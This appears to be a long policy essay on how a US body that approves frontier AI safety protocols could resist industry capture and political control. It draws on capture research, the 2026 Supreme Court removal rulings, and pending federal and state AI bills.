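The main lesson from Gujarat should hold for AI. If a developer can't choose its assessor, the assessor can't win more work by being lenient, regardless of the number of developers. The present arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old one. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their labs with access like that of employees. Better access is valuable, but the companies still decide which evaluators to let in. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already begun.

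The approver would need to back-check a much larger share of assessments. If five developers each brought it two cases a year, repeating a fifth of the assessments would produce only two back-checks a year, too few to show whether any assessor was biased. The approver would have to repeat all ten, which it could probably afford, given how much money depends on each decision.

Repeating a test should be easier for an AI model than for a factory in Gujarat, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, whereas a second team can test an identical copy of the model. But repeat tests would check only the measurements. Approval also depends on whether the developer ran the right tests and whether its safeguards are good enough for the danger, and honest assessors might disagree about both. If an approver paid bonuses for agreement on those questions, assessors would learn to guess what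 their colleagues thought.

The shortage of assessors also makes a draw easier for a developer to undermine. If just four organisations are qualified and two have consulting contracts with the developer, only the other two can be drawn, and a well-funded developer could offer them contracts as well. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring assessors from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as US law has restricted what financial auditors can sell to their clients since 2002.

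### Patent examiners and their future employers

Approvers' employees may favour companies that they hope will hire them. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) followed just over a million applications to the US patent office between 2001 and 2015. They recorded who examined each one, what the examiner decided and, for examiners who left to practise patent law, which firm hired them. Most joined law firms that file applications for inventors and pay much better than the government.

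One study found that patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The result held when the study compared each examiner's decisions on a future employer with their decisions on other firms. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work, and towards firms near their old university. This pattern is hard to explain if examiners simply went to work for firms whose applications had impressed them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality.

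This evidence comes closer to Moss and Carpenter's standard than most evidence of capture. It shows a shift in the firms' favour and lower patent quality, but it doesn't show that the firms intended the shift. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same figures as an explicit deal.

Findings from other agencies are mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research on bank examiners that found no sign of capture. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC tended to hire its tougher lawyers, presumably because toughness had shown their skill. Chicago Booth reports that over five years former SEC staff filed 789 notices of their intent to represent companies before the agency, but that nobody had proved an exchange of favours. The merits of moving from regulator to industry seem to differ from agency to agency, as *The Good and Bad of the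 Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) also argues.

An AI approver could resemble either the patent office or the SEC. If developers wanted staff who could find serious faults before the next review, they might hire the reviewers who had found the most serious ones. They would need to know who those reviewers were, so publishing technical findings under reviewers' names might encourage rigour. The AI case is worse than the patent office in one respect, because a reviewer of frontier protocols would deal almost entirely with potential employers, while most of a patent examiner's cases came from firms that would never hire them.

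### Lobbying and election money

The best-known study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), predates most of the events in this account. It draws on interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers consider, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The interviews provide informed opinion about how influence works, but don't show that it changed any particular decision.

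Since then the companies have spent much more. According to their disclosures to Congress, OpenAI spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.8 million the year before, and Anthropic spent about $3.1 million, up from $0.7 million. Meta, which also lobbies on many other issues, spent about $26 million.

Election spending is larger still. Federal Election Commission records show that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main political fund supporting President Trump. That is two and a half times what Congress allocates to the US institute in a year. The Brockmans and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also back Leading the Future, a fund that opposes state-by-state regulation of AI. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York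 legislator who had sponsored a bill on frontier AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

This evidence doesn't prove that a donor bought a decision. It also only partly fits Stigler's theory, because he expected a compact industry to act together and these companies are funding opposing sides. A divided industry might find it harder to weaken the rules for everyone, but each developer would still want lenient treatment for itself, and the money goes to the politicians who could arrange it.

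### Who is qualified to judge a protocol

An approver needs people who understand how developers train, test and safeguard frontier models, and most of these people learned this by working for the developers. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors. Evaluators and company staff often know each other socially and share ideas about which risks matter, so even an evaluator with no financial interest might miss the same danger as the developer.

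Excluding everyone who has worked at a developer would remove much of this bias, but it would also leave the approver dependent on the companies to explain their own systems. Hiring from them is also politically risky, as the removal of Collin Burns from the US institute showed. As a compromise, Mehta suggests that groups responding to reports of danger include rotating technical staff from the labs, who would recuse themselves from certain cases. This could work for technical advice but is less suitable for a binding vote, because an employee of one developer would be ruling on its competitors.

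Shares create a more direct conflict of interest. Developers pay experienced researchers partly in equity, which can be worth far more than years of a government salary. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators should not assess a company if they or their immediate family hold its shares. This rule is too narrow for approvers, because someone with shares in Anthropic could profit by delaying OpenAI and would therefore have a conflict in nearly every important case.

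### Does political insulation help?

A $25 million donation buys less influence over commissioners who don't take instructions from the president. Wilf-Townsend thinks this independence will become more valuable if a few AI companies turn into "national champions", because a government that depends on such firms will be tempted to trade favours with them.

Companies can still influence the approver's own staff. Political interference can't explain the patent examiners' leniency, since they were career officials deciding routine cases with little supervision. Insulating approvers from politicians may even remove a check on industry influence. The Civil Aeronautics Board was an independent commission, yet it protected established airlines for four decades until politicians ended that protection. Senate hearings exposed the cost to passengers, President Carter appointed the economist Alfred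 Kahn to chair the board in 1977, and Congress deregulated the airlines the following year.

The benefit of insulating an approver from political pressure depends on whether its staff then become easier for developers to influence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer with a weak protocol has a 30% chance of getting it approved through political pressure and, independently, a 10% chance through influence over the approver's staff. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37%. If insulation cuts the first chance to 5% and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to about 15%. But if the staff become easier to influence because politicians no longer watch them, the benefit shrinks, and it disappears once the chance of influencing them reaches about 34%.

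Insulating the approver from politicians is therefore likely to reduce industry capture when companies can influence it more easily through politicians than directly, as seems to have been the case in the United States in 2026. Insulation would help less when few politicians cared about AI and reviewers expected to work for the developers later. Legislators could still oversee the approver without regaining control of individual cases, by holding hearings, commissioning audits of its past decisions and changing the general rules.

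### Conflict-of-interest rules

Cooling-off periods stop officials from working or lobbying for the companies they regulated for some time after they leave. US law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, but they can take a job with a company the agency regulates. The ban applies only above a certain salary, and some regulators seem to keep their pay just below that threshold. A lobbying ban also wouldn't affect the incentive in the patent study, which was the prospect of a job.

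A ban on industry employment would be more effective but would make recruitment harder. Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend one based on their evidence, because it could put off talented applicants and because the hope of a better job may make officials work harder. Both problems would be serious in AI, where few people are qualified. A one-year ban with continued pay might be reasonable for reviewers who decide cases, while junior testers might need only to disclose job discussions and withdraw from the affected cases.

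Federal officials already commit a crime if they take part in a decision that affects their own financial interests, and those who must divest can postpone the tax on their gains. Divesting is harder for employees of private companies, which often control when and to whom they may sell their shares. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms let it cancel departing employees' vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement that included a promise not to criticise it. A recruit to an approver shouldn't need a developer's permission to get rid of a conflict of interest. Congress could require developers to buy back the shares at an independent valuation when an employee joins the approver.

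Random assignment works best at preventing developers from choosing their assessors. It does much less to stop assessors from favouring companies that might later hire them. The patent office already assigned applications more or less at random within each technical field, and its examiners still favoured their later employers. An approver would also need limits on employment and full back-checks by people who don't know the first assessor's conclusion.

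**Public-interest groups** could watch the regulator. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving such a group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to take the company to court. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group, and other groups could compete to replace one that gave in. For AI, group members would need security clearances to see the most dangerous findings, and the right to sue could slow releases considerably.

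These groups can also have ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An approver should therefore apply the same disclosure rules to these groups as to its own staff, and could rotate the seat among organisations with different donors.

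## What US constitutional law now allows

Congress can decide whom a body that approves AI safety protocols may hire and which shares its staff may own, but it probably can no longer stop the president from firing the body's leaders. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. Their reasoning applies to nearly every commission that regulates private companies.

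### From a postmaster to the Federal Trade Commission

Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Impeachment is the only way of removing executive officials that the Constitution mentions. The Supreme Court first dealt with removal at length in *Myers v. United States* (1926), after President Wilson dismissed the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Chief Justice Taft ruled the law unconstitutional. He reasoned that presidents need help to carry out the laws, so they must be able to remove helpers for whom they can no longer be responsible.

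Nine years later the Court made a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, without alleging any of the faults that the statute required for removal. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices unanimously ruled for the estate. They described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that it exercised no part of the executive power. Congress later created dozens of commissions whose members had similar protection from removal.

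The Court began to narrow the exception in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010). It struck down a double layer of protection, in which securities commissioners could dismiss members of an accounting board only for cause and the president could dismiss the commissioners only for cause. In *Seila Law* (2020) it ruled that the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could not have such protection either. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could fix this by making the bureau a commission with several members. Anyone designing an AI regulator in 2020 would have had good reason to choose that structure.

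In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no fault and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned, so the Supreme Court decided only Slaughter's case, ruling against her on 29 June 2026.

### The majority's reasoning

Roberts, who wrote for the majority, started from the framers' decision to have one president instead of an executive council, so that voters would know whom to blame when the government did badly. He argued that a president who can't dismiss subordinates can't fairly answer for what they do. He found the same view in the First Congress, which set up the first departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president already had the power to dismiss their heads.

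The Supreme Court then asked whether the FTC exercises executive power. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court, and rulings since *Humphrey's Executor* had classed all three activities as executive. The Court stated the test broadly: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power". The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

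Roberts also doubted that protected commissions had ever been free of politics. He argued that officials who lose the president's oversight also lose the president's protection, which often results in "increased subservience to congressional direction". He quoted that phrase from an earlier opinion and cited Kagan's *Presidential Administration* in support, although Kagan joined the dissent.

Neither citation is evidence of how often this happens, but an AI approver would face the danger he described. A senator from a developer's home state could threaten the approver's budget, and commissioners without a president's support might give in. But Congress has the same power over the budget whether or not the president can dismiss the commissioners. At-will removal helps only if the president is willing to defend the approver against Congress. If the president and the senator want the same protocol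 approved, at-will removal makes it harder for the commissioners to resist.

### Gorsuch and Sotomayor on the consequences

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about a side effect of the ruling. He argued that Congress gave commissions broad powers to make rules and settle disputes, possibly because it believed that presidents would not control them. Presidents now control the commissions and can use several agencies together. A company that has displeased the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but not if it also faces a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution based on a third agency's regulations.

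Gorsuch also pointed out that Congress would struggle to take these powers back, because a president can veto the attempt. Congress may then need two-thirds of both houses to retrieve a power it delegated by simple majority. It could avoid this problem by setting an expiry date on the powers of a body that approves AI safety protocols, so that they lapse unless renewed, but an approaching renewal also puts pressure on the regulator.

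Justice Gorsuch wants the courts to stop Congress from handing over so much power by enforcing the nondelegation doctrine, under which only Congress may make laws that govern private conduct, and the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear statutory authority for an extraordinary power. The major questions doctrine is already a serious obstacle for any agency that claims an old statute lets it approve AI safety protocols. If other justices adopted Gorsuch's stricter view of nondelegation, an AI law that told an approver only to prevent "unreasonable" risk might also be struck down.

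Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented. She argued that the Constitution largely leaves the structure of offices to Congress, and that Congress and presidents of both parties had been creating protected commissions since 1887. Alexander Hamilton had written in *The Federalist* that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Roberts replied that scholars still dispute what Hamilton meant by "displace" and that Hamilton later described removal as part of the executive power.

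Sotomayor's practical argument matters more for designing a body that would approve AI safety protocols. She warned that a commission's other safeguards become much weaker without removal protection. A president can defeat a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, cut short a long term, or leave a commission with only its chair. The FTC had only two members left when she wrote. She expected the ruling to affect dozens of bodies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of whose members Trump had already dismissed.

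### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, Roberts wrote for a different majority in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve whose term runs until 2038, after a housing official accused her of mortgage fraud. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the central bank's 111-year history. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. The Court did not decide whether the accusation was true or whether it would justify dismissal.

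The justices decided that the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal is constitutional. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and private shareholders chose most of the directors. Hamilton had warned that even the suspicion of political control would destroy confidence in such a bank. Roberts concluded that the founding generation had accepted monetary policy independent of the president and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition.

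The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between that decision and *Slaughter*. She also thought the question needed more than a few paragraphs, especially as the government had not challenged the removal protection itself. For now, the Federal Reserve is the only exception the Court has recognised for officials of this rank.

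An AI approver would have an equally good practical case for independence, because people would also trust its approvals less if they suspected political control. But the Court relied on history as well as practical value, and nothing like AI approval existed in 1791.

Congress might not be able to avoid the problem by giving AI approval to the Federal Reserve. Roberts wrote in a footnote that the Supreme Court had upheld the Federal Reserve with its existing powers, but had not suggested that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". He did not rule out such additions, but judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is far from monetary policy. A developer that was refused approval could challenge the new power in court, and the case might reopen the question of the governors' own protection from removal. Few members of Congress would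 want to risk the central bank's independence to get an independent AI regulator. The Federal Reserve could more safely examine how banks use AI as part of its existing supervision.

### How the rulings would apply to an AI approver

No AI approver exists yet, so its legal position can only be inferred. There is a strong case that a body with power to grant or refuse binding permission would be executive. Congress would forbid developers to proceed without approval, and the body would apply that prohibition to particular companies, which fits the Court's description of executing a congressional mandate against private parties. A refusal would also be a final decision in the agency's own proceedings, and the power to make such decisions is one of those that made the FTC executive. Calling the members scientific experts would not change the body's status, because the Court had already described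 the FTC as a body of experts in 1935.

A body that only investigates and reports has a better chance of keeping leaders whom the president can't dismiss. The Supreme Court said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with Congress's own functions, citing a 1976 decision that distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. Congress might therefore be able to create an office that tests frontier models and reports to Congress, with a director protected from dismissal by the president. Such an office could publish findings that the White House wanted to suppress, which the US institute could not do in 2026.

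Even this is uncertain. Sotomayor's list of bodies at risk includes the Chemical Safety Board, whose job is to investigate accidents. The testing office would also need access to models. If it could fine a developer that refused or sue for access, it would look more like an executive agency, because the majority placed the power to seek court orders at the core of executive authority. It might instead have to rely on subpoenas from congressional committees or on developers' consent. If Congress made a favourable report a condition of releasing a model, a court would probably treat the report as an approval.

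Congress might still be able to give an approver's members a narrower protection by forbidding the White House to instruct them on a particular developer's protocol. Taft accepted in *Myers* that a president can't properly control an official's decision in some cases decided after a hearing, but he added that the president could still dismiss the official afterwards because of it. Commissioners would therefore have a legal reason to refuse instructions from the president's staff, but they would know that the president could dismiss them for how they voted.

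### Which tools survive

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress still designs federal agencies and that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules on how agencies make decisions. The table shows how the two rulings apply to the main tools for insulating agencies from political pressure. Its legal positions are inferences, since the Court ruled directly only on the removal of FTC members and Federal Reserve governors.

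| Tool | Position after *Slaughter* | Value for an AI approver |
|---|---|---|
| Several members | Survives | A president must persuade or replace a majority |
| Fixed terms without removal protection | Survive | They limit how long a member stays but don't guarantee any time in office |
| Professional qualifications | Survive if reasonable | They exclude unqualified allies, but not qualified ones |
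| Senate confirmation | Survives | Senators can reject a replacement |
| Quorums and special majorities | Probably survive | They can stop a depleted commission from acting |
| Written reasons | Survive | A new majority must still explain its decisions |
| Court review | Survives | Judges can set aside unlawful decisions, whoever made them |
| Party balance | Uncertain | It gives the other party a vote and access to files while its members remain |
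| Civil service protection | Uncertain | It shields the staff who test models and assess protocols |
| Specialist courts with protected judges | Uncertain | They could hear appeals against the approver |
| For-cause protection for approving members | Very probably lost | A president can dismiss a member over a pending case |

A fixed term now gives officials much less job security than it used to. The law never expressly protected members of the Securities and Exchange Commission from dismissal, but presidents and courts generally assumed that they were protected. Gorsuch notes that this assumption has now ended. Roberts explained in *Cook* that the end date of an unprotected term limits how long an official can serve but does not guarantee service until then.

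Quorums and supermajorities may now be the most useful tools for protecting independence. Suppose a commission has five seats, no more than three members may belong to one party, and every approval needs four votes. The president's party needs at least one vote from outside. If the president dismisses both outside members, the remaining three can't approve anything, and every developer has to wait, including the president's allies. The rule works only if the law requires four votes even when seats are empty. It would fail if the law treated a protocol as approved whenever the commission missed a deadline, because a president could then get every weak protocol approved by dismissing two members.

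The special majority also depends on party balance, whose legality *Slaughter* left unsettled. A party-balance rule restricts whom the president may choose, and a challenger could argue that this interferes with the executive power much as removal protection did. If courts struck down the rule, a president could eventually fill all five seats with allies. Even if the rule is valid, a president can weaken it by choosing an independent or a member of the other party who already agrees with the administration.

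The approver's staff would also have uncertain protection from dismissal. Many senior officials below the commissioners would be "inferior officers", who have some executive authority but work under a superior. The Court has twice upheld limits on dismissing certain inferior officers, and it did not revisit those decisions in *Slaughter*. But at the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that the logic of the administration's position extended to inferior officers and perhaps to career staff. A president can also reduce staff protection without a new ruling, because civil service law makes an exception for posts that influence policy. In 2026 the administration applied that exception to tens of thousands more positions. An engineer who sets the level of danger at which the approver must refuse a model could plausibly hold such a post.

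Specialist courts might protect at least some decision-makers. In *Slaughter* the majority left open whether judges of bodies such as the Tax Court may have protected terms. Congress might create a similar court to hear appeals from the AI approver, where developers could challenge refusals and public-interest groups could challenge lenient approvals. Having the court grant the approvals itself would be riskier. In 1958 the Supreme Court upheld protection for a commission that only decided claims for wartime losses, but it relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. A tribunal that also wrote safety standards would be much more like the FTC.

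If Congress tries for-cause protection, it should decide in advance what happens if the courts strike it down. In earlier cases the Court removed the unlawful protection and left the agency's powers in place. A law meant to create an independent approver could therefore end up giving the president direct control of AI releases. Congress could prevent this by specifying that the approval power ends if the protection is struck down, but the country would then have no approver.

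*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, so a state can still protect the members of its own AI commission from removal if its constitution allows this. But Congress could override the state's law, and the commission would have no control over federal agencies.

### White House review

Presidents can also influence commissions without dismissing anyone. Executive Order 14215, issued in February 2025, ended the commissions' exemption from White House review of their draft rules. It also lets the president's budget director adjust an agency's spending to match the president's priorities. Under the order, officials need permission to adopt a legal interpretation that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks.

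This review covers general rules, so it would probably apply to an AI approver's standards for all developers, but normally not to a decision on one developer's protocol. The clause on legal interpretation could affect those individual decisions too. If the statute required "adequate" safeguards and the attorney general announced that a particular kind of filter was adequate, commissioners would have to accept that reading in each case.

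A later president could repeal the order with a signature. Until then, the White House can use it to shape an approver's work before any dispute becomes serious enough for a dismissal. *Slaughter* makes the order harder to resist, because the president can now fire a commissioner for ignoring it.

### Limits on using private bodies

If the president can control any public approver, Congress might prefer to give the decision to a private organisation, but the Constitution limits this too. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The Court objected in part that the law let companies regulate their competitors. An approval board run by the leading AI developers would be open to the same objection.

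Private bodies can do much of the work of regulation if a public agency stays in charge. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a revised coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it similarly let a private company help run a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions. By this reasoning, a private assessor could test a model and recommend approval, but a public agency would need the power to overrule it. The president could very probably fire the head of that agency at will.

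Congress can't escape these limits by making a body legally private. It set up the accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund* as a private non-profit corporation, but both sides agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Court applied the removal rules to it. Wilf-Townsend, who favours giving private auditors a large role, sees signs that the Court may tighten the limits on delegating power to private bodies. He therefore treats absolute independence as neither possible nor desirable.

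### How much the ruling changes

In *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the decision is wrong but changes little. Presidents could already choose the chair of most commissions, and the chair sets priorities. The Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality rules under President Obama's chair and repealed them under President Trump's, without anyone dismissing a commissioner. MacCarthy adds that the Food and Drug Administration never had removal protection, and that custom kept politicians out of its scientific decisions.

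Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling matters a great deal for AI. One of the most popular ideas for governing AI was a commission whose members the president could not freely dismiss. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan relied on an independent oversight body, and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023. He observes that the Court removed that option just as the government's treatment of Anthropic was showing the dangers of direct political control.

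MacCarthy is persuasive about general policy, which changed with the president long before 2026. But an AI approver would mostly decide individual cases, where the loss of independence is greater. A chair who wanted to approve an ally's weak protocol used to need the votes of colleagues whom the president could not dismiss for refusing. MacCarthy accepts that a president can now remove any commissioner inclined to vote against the president's wishes. The custom that he says protected drug reviewers is also a weak substitute, since it failed at the Food and Drug Administration in 2025.

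He would still choose a bipartisan commission for a new digital regulator, because a commission would offer some protection and an agency with a single head would offer no more. That advice also applies to AI approval. A president who wants a protocol approved can dismiss a single administrator and appoint an acting replacement the same day. If the decision belongs to a commission with a strict quorum, the president may have to dismiss several people in public and then wait for the Senate to confirm their successors.

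## Proposed designs tested on one case

The main proposals before Congress would give power over dangerous models to the Commerce Department and leave much of the assessment to private organisations. None of them would create a commission. Some states have passed audit or verification laws. A hypothetical case shows how the designs differ. An approver refuses a leading developer's protocol two months before an election, and the president wants the refusal reversed.

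### From an oversight body to a Commerce office

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 licensing plan was a short outline that did not specify how many members its "independent oversight body" would have or who could remove them. Congress never enacted the plan, but it is still the clearest federal proposal for a public body that could refuse a developer permission in advance.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee worked on in the last week of June 2026, is much more modest. It would give the US institute a statute and a little more money, and order a study of moving the institute out of NIST and giving it more powers, Transformer reports. Some legislators have discussed moving the institute to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. A move might reduce that conflict, but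 the institute would still belong to a department whose head the president can dismiss.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went further in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June. It would take the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the institute's director. The institute would license independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess whether developers meet safety criteria. These organizations would audit frontier developers twice a year. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the audits and to the data developers would have to share. The clause overriding state laws hurt the draft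 more, losing it most of its Democratic support.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of their draft as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It is the main rival to the bill Anthropic later circulated. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, to set minimum requirements for safety protocols and license the verification organizations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these organizations. The organization would report at least every six months on whether the developer's protocol and safeguards were adequate.

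A developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended correction, and the organization would then have seven days to judge that response. But no developer would need approval before releasing a model. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although the Under Secretary's regulations might make some corrections compulsory.

Only the Commerce Secretary could stop a model, and only over an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A verification organization that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a renewable 90-day final order. The Secretary would have to consult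 the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice.

The bill would take away much of the states' power in this field. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the bill would override. The bill would also ban any state rule that makes approval a condition of releasing a model, so a state could not set up an approver with protected members.

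### Anthropic's draft, the Senate talks and Amodei's plan

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Neely explains in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) that the department would have to ask a judge to block a release.

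Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which was the focus of news coverage. The more important difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision in court later, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a judge first. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

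Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticises his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The company has since promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

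Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, have been negotiating another bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold. If that is right, one developer's objections delayed the whole law, which could matter far more than reversing a single decision.

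Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more ambitious plan in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan is an early outline. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

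Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, points out that Democrats will then control both chambers and may pass a bill. Trump could still veto it, so he will strongly influence how much power any approver has over his own administration.

### State audits and verification pilots

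Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. Kalkar and colleagues found that the law doesn't assign any state body to designate auditors, which leaves room for disagreement about who qualifies.

A Connecticut law of May 2026 created a voluntary pilot in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection can select up to five verification organizations to assess AI systems against state standards. A company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. A California law passed in September requires the state to designate verification organizations, but developers do not have to hire one.

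These laws may produce trained assessors whom a future approver could use, but they don't give anyone the power to refuse a protocol.

### Separating measurement from decision

Some supporters of private verification think it is a mistake to look for an independent decision-maker. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman divides AI governance into two jobs. The first is measuring what a model can do and how dangerous it is, which he wants to move as far from politics as possible. The second is deciding how much danger is acceptable and what to do about it, which he would leave to elected and accountable institutions.

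In Freedman's design, accredited private testers would compete to find and reduce risks. They would work to standards set by Congress or by regulation and report to the US institute. A tester that stopped being independent would lose its accreditation. States, the federal government and the public could use the same findings, so no administration could suppress findings it disliked.

Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes verification organizations and welcomed the FRONTIER Act (Fathom, 2026). His article also overstates how far the idea has spread. He writes that Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills establishing independent verification, but Virginia's law only orders a study of whether it would be useful.

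The division is sensible and resembles the one central bankers make between choosing a goal and pursuing it, but it is harder to maintain in practice. The FRONTIER Act, which Fathom supports, defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private organization applying this definition would have to decide how many jobs or medical discoveries justify a given chance of disaster, which is the kind of choice Freedman wants politicians to make.

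An unsigned comment beneath Freedman's article raises a more serious problem by asking what would make an administration honour a measurement it dislikes. In June the Commerce Department forced two models off the market without waiting for independent testers to agree. Auditors in other fields also have law and liability behind them, whereas Freedman relies on testers earning credibility over time.

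Freedman's design does little to address this problem. The US institute, which would receive the findings, answers to the Commerce Secretary, and the administration has already stopped it from publishing reports. Whoever grants accreditation can also threaten to withdraw it. Sending each finding to Congress and the states when it goes to the institute would make it much harder to hide, but officials could still fail to act on it.

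The Federation of American Scientists proposes a variant for the classified tests under the June executive order. Research centres that the government funds but doesn't run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models, and federal agencies would make the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. But they do depend on the Defense Department, so they are less protected from a president than from industry.

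### Private bodies as a partial buffer

Wilf-Townsend makes a more cautious case for private assessors. A president can give a federal agency instructions every day, but would deal with a licensed organization only when its licence was granted or reviewed. Nobody could dismiss its leaders by letter. A long licence that the government could end only through a formal process would protect the organization further.

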